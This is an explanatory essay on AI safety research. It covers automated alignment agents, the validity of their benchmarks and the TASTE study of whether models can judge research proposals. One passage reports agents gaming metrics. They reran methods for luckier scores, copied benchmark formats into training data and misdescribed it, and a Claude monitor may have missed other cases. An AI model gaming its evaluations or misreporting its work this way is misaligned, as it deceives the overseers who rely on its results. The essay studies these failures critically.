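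A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model was honest on 40% of test items before training and 91% afterwards, the method closed 51 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 85%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model doesn't improve on even one benchmark.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found methods that worked for all ten alignment failures. The gains also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all automated conversations designed to provoke the failures. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

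The comparison with people favored the agents in two ways. The 28 human researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea, but they could not revise it after seeing its results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as direct. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, so letting it try 150 methods is a realistic way to use it.

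The accuracy of all these scores depends on whether the benchmarks measure the intended failures, and the researchers have some good evidence that they do. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, but methods that improved scores on several benchmarks usually worked on new ones. Campbell and Fiske recommended this kind of check.

The evidence is weaker for deception. The three benchmarks the agents worked on were all parts of MASK, which counts some role-play as lying. A model could therefore improve on all three partly by refusing to play a character. The unseen benchmark came from a different source, and the automated conversations did not reuse MASK's scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged those conversations, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model behind the agents, as LLM judges often do.

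The training may also have done harm that the scores did not show. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the researchers' check for lost ability because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data and described it as something else. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. The monitor was also a Claude model, and it may have missed other cases. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar problems at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where agents sometimes cheated blatantly and sometimes raised a metric without achieving the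 task's purpose. Researchers who read the agents' long logs often misunderstood what had happened.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that work without such benchmarks poses the greater danger. They imagine a developer that uses AI agents to gather evidence that the next AI system is safe. Even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research, the evidence could contain mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. The forum version of the paper adds that different pieces of evidence may share mistakes because the agents have the same weights and training data.

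### What an expert's preference measures

Deciding which research to do is a task without a benchmark score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do it by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed and revised their ratings.

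The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The other 18 did no better than chance. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

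The lowest score was about 41%, which could easily be due to chance with 19 models and only 92 pairs. A score far enough below 50% would be evidence that a model can tell the proposals apart but picks the ones the experts like less. Such a model would need a different standard of quality more than greater ability.

The labels need to be checked as carefully as the models. Researchers who rated proposals alone agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. The 77% therefore applies to pairs that looked clear to at least one expert, and much of real research planning involves closer choices.

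The 77% is also an indirect estimate. Often no second researcher had rated both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from two other researchers, who might use the scale differently. Baig and colleagues think this makes the estimate slightly too low.

Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the label and the comparison scores each pick it with the same probability $p$, with independent errors. They would then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.77 gives a $p$ of about 0.87. A perfect judge of research would match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. But the label and the scores could also agree 77% of the time because the experts share a preference for certain kinds of research, and their labels might then be no better than chance at picking useful work.

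The discussions give a better idea of what the labels contain. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Why two researchers disagreed | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| They expected different results or different behaviour from future AI systems | 23% | An experiment, if anyone can run it |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | A decision about what "better" means |
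| One misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer question or proposal |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may settle a difference in expectations only because one researcher is more persuasive. The researchers had little time for discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals.

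Part of the gap between models and experts also comes from how the models handled the instructions. Both were told to judge a proposal's quality and not to focus on how well it answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did not follow this guidance. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. The models may be better at judging research than their scores suggest, but a research manager who wanted them to follow the guidance would be right to count this as a failure.

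A label based on a later outcome would depend less on the experts' taste. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations, but popular papers are not always good, and its developers suspect that the measure is flawed. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that judged research ideas by how later experiments turned out. A model could do well on such a test and still disagree with experts about which experiments are worth running. Experimental results could test the experts' differing expectations about existing AI systems, but would not show how to weigh importance against feasibility. For a proposal about systems that nobody has built, the results may arrive only after the developer has had to choose.
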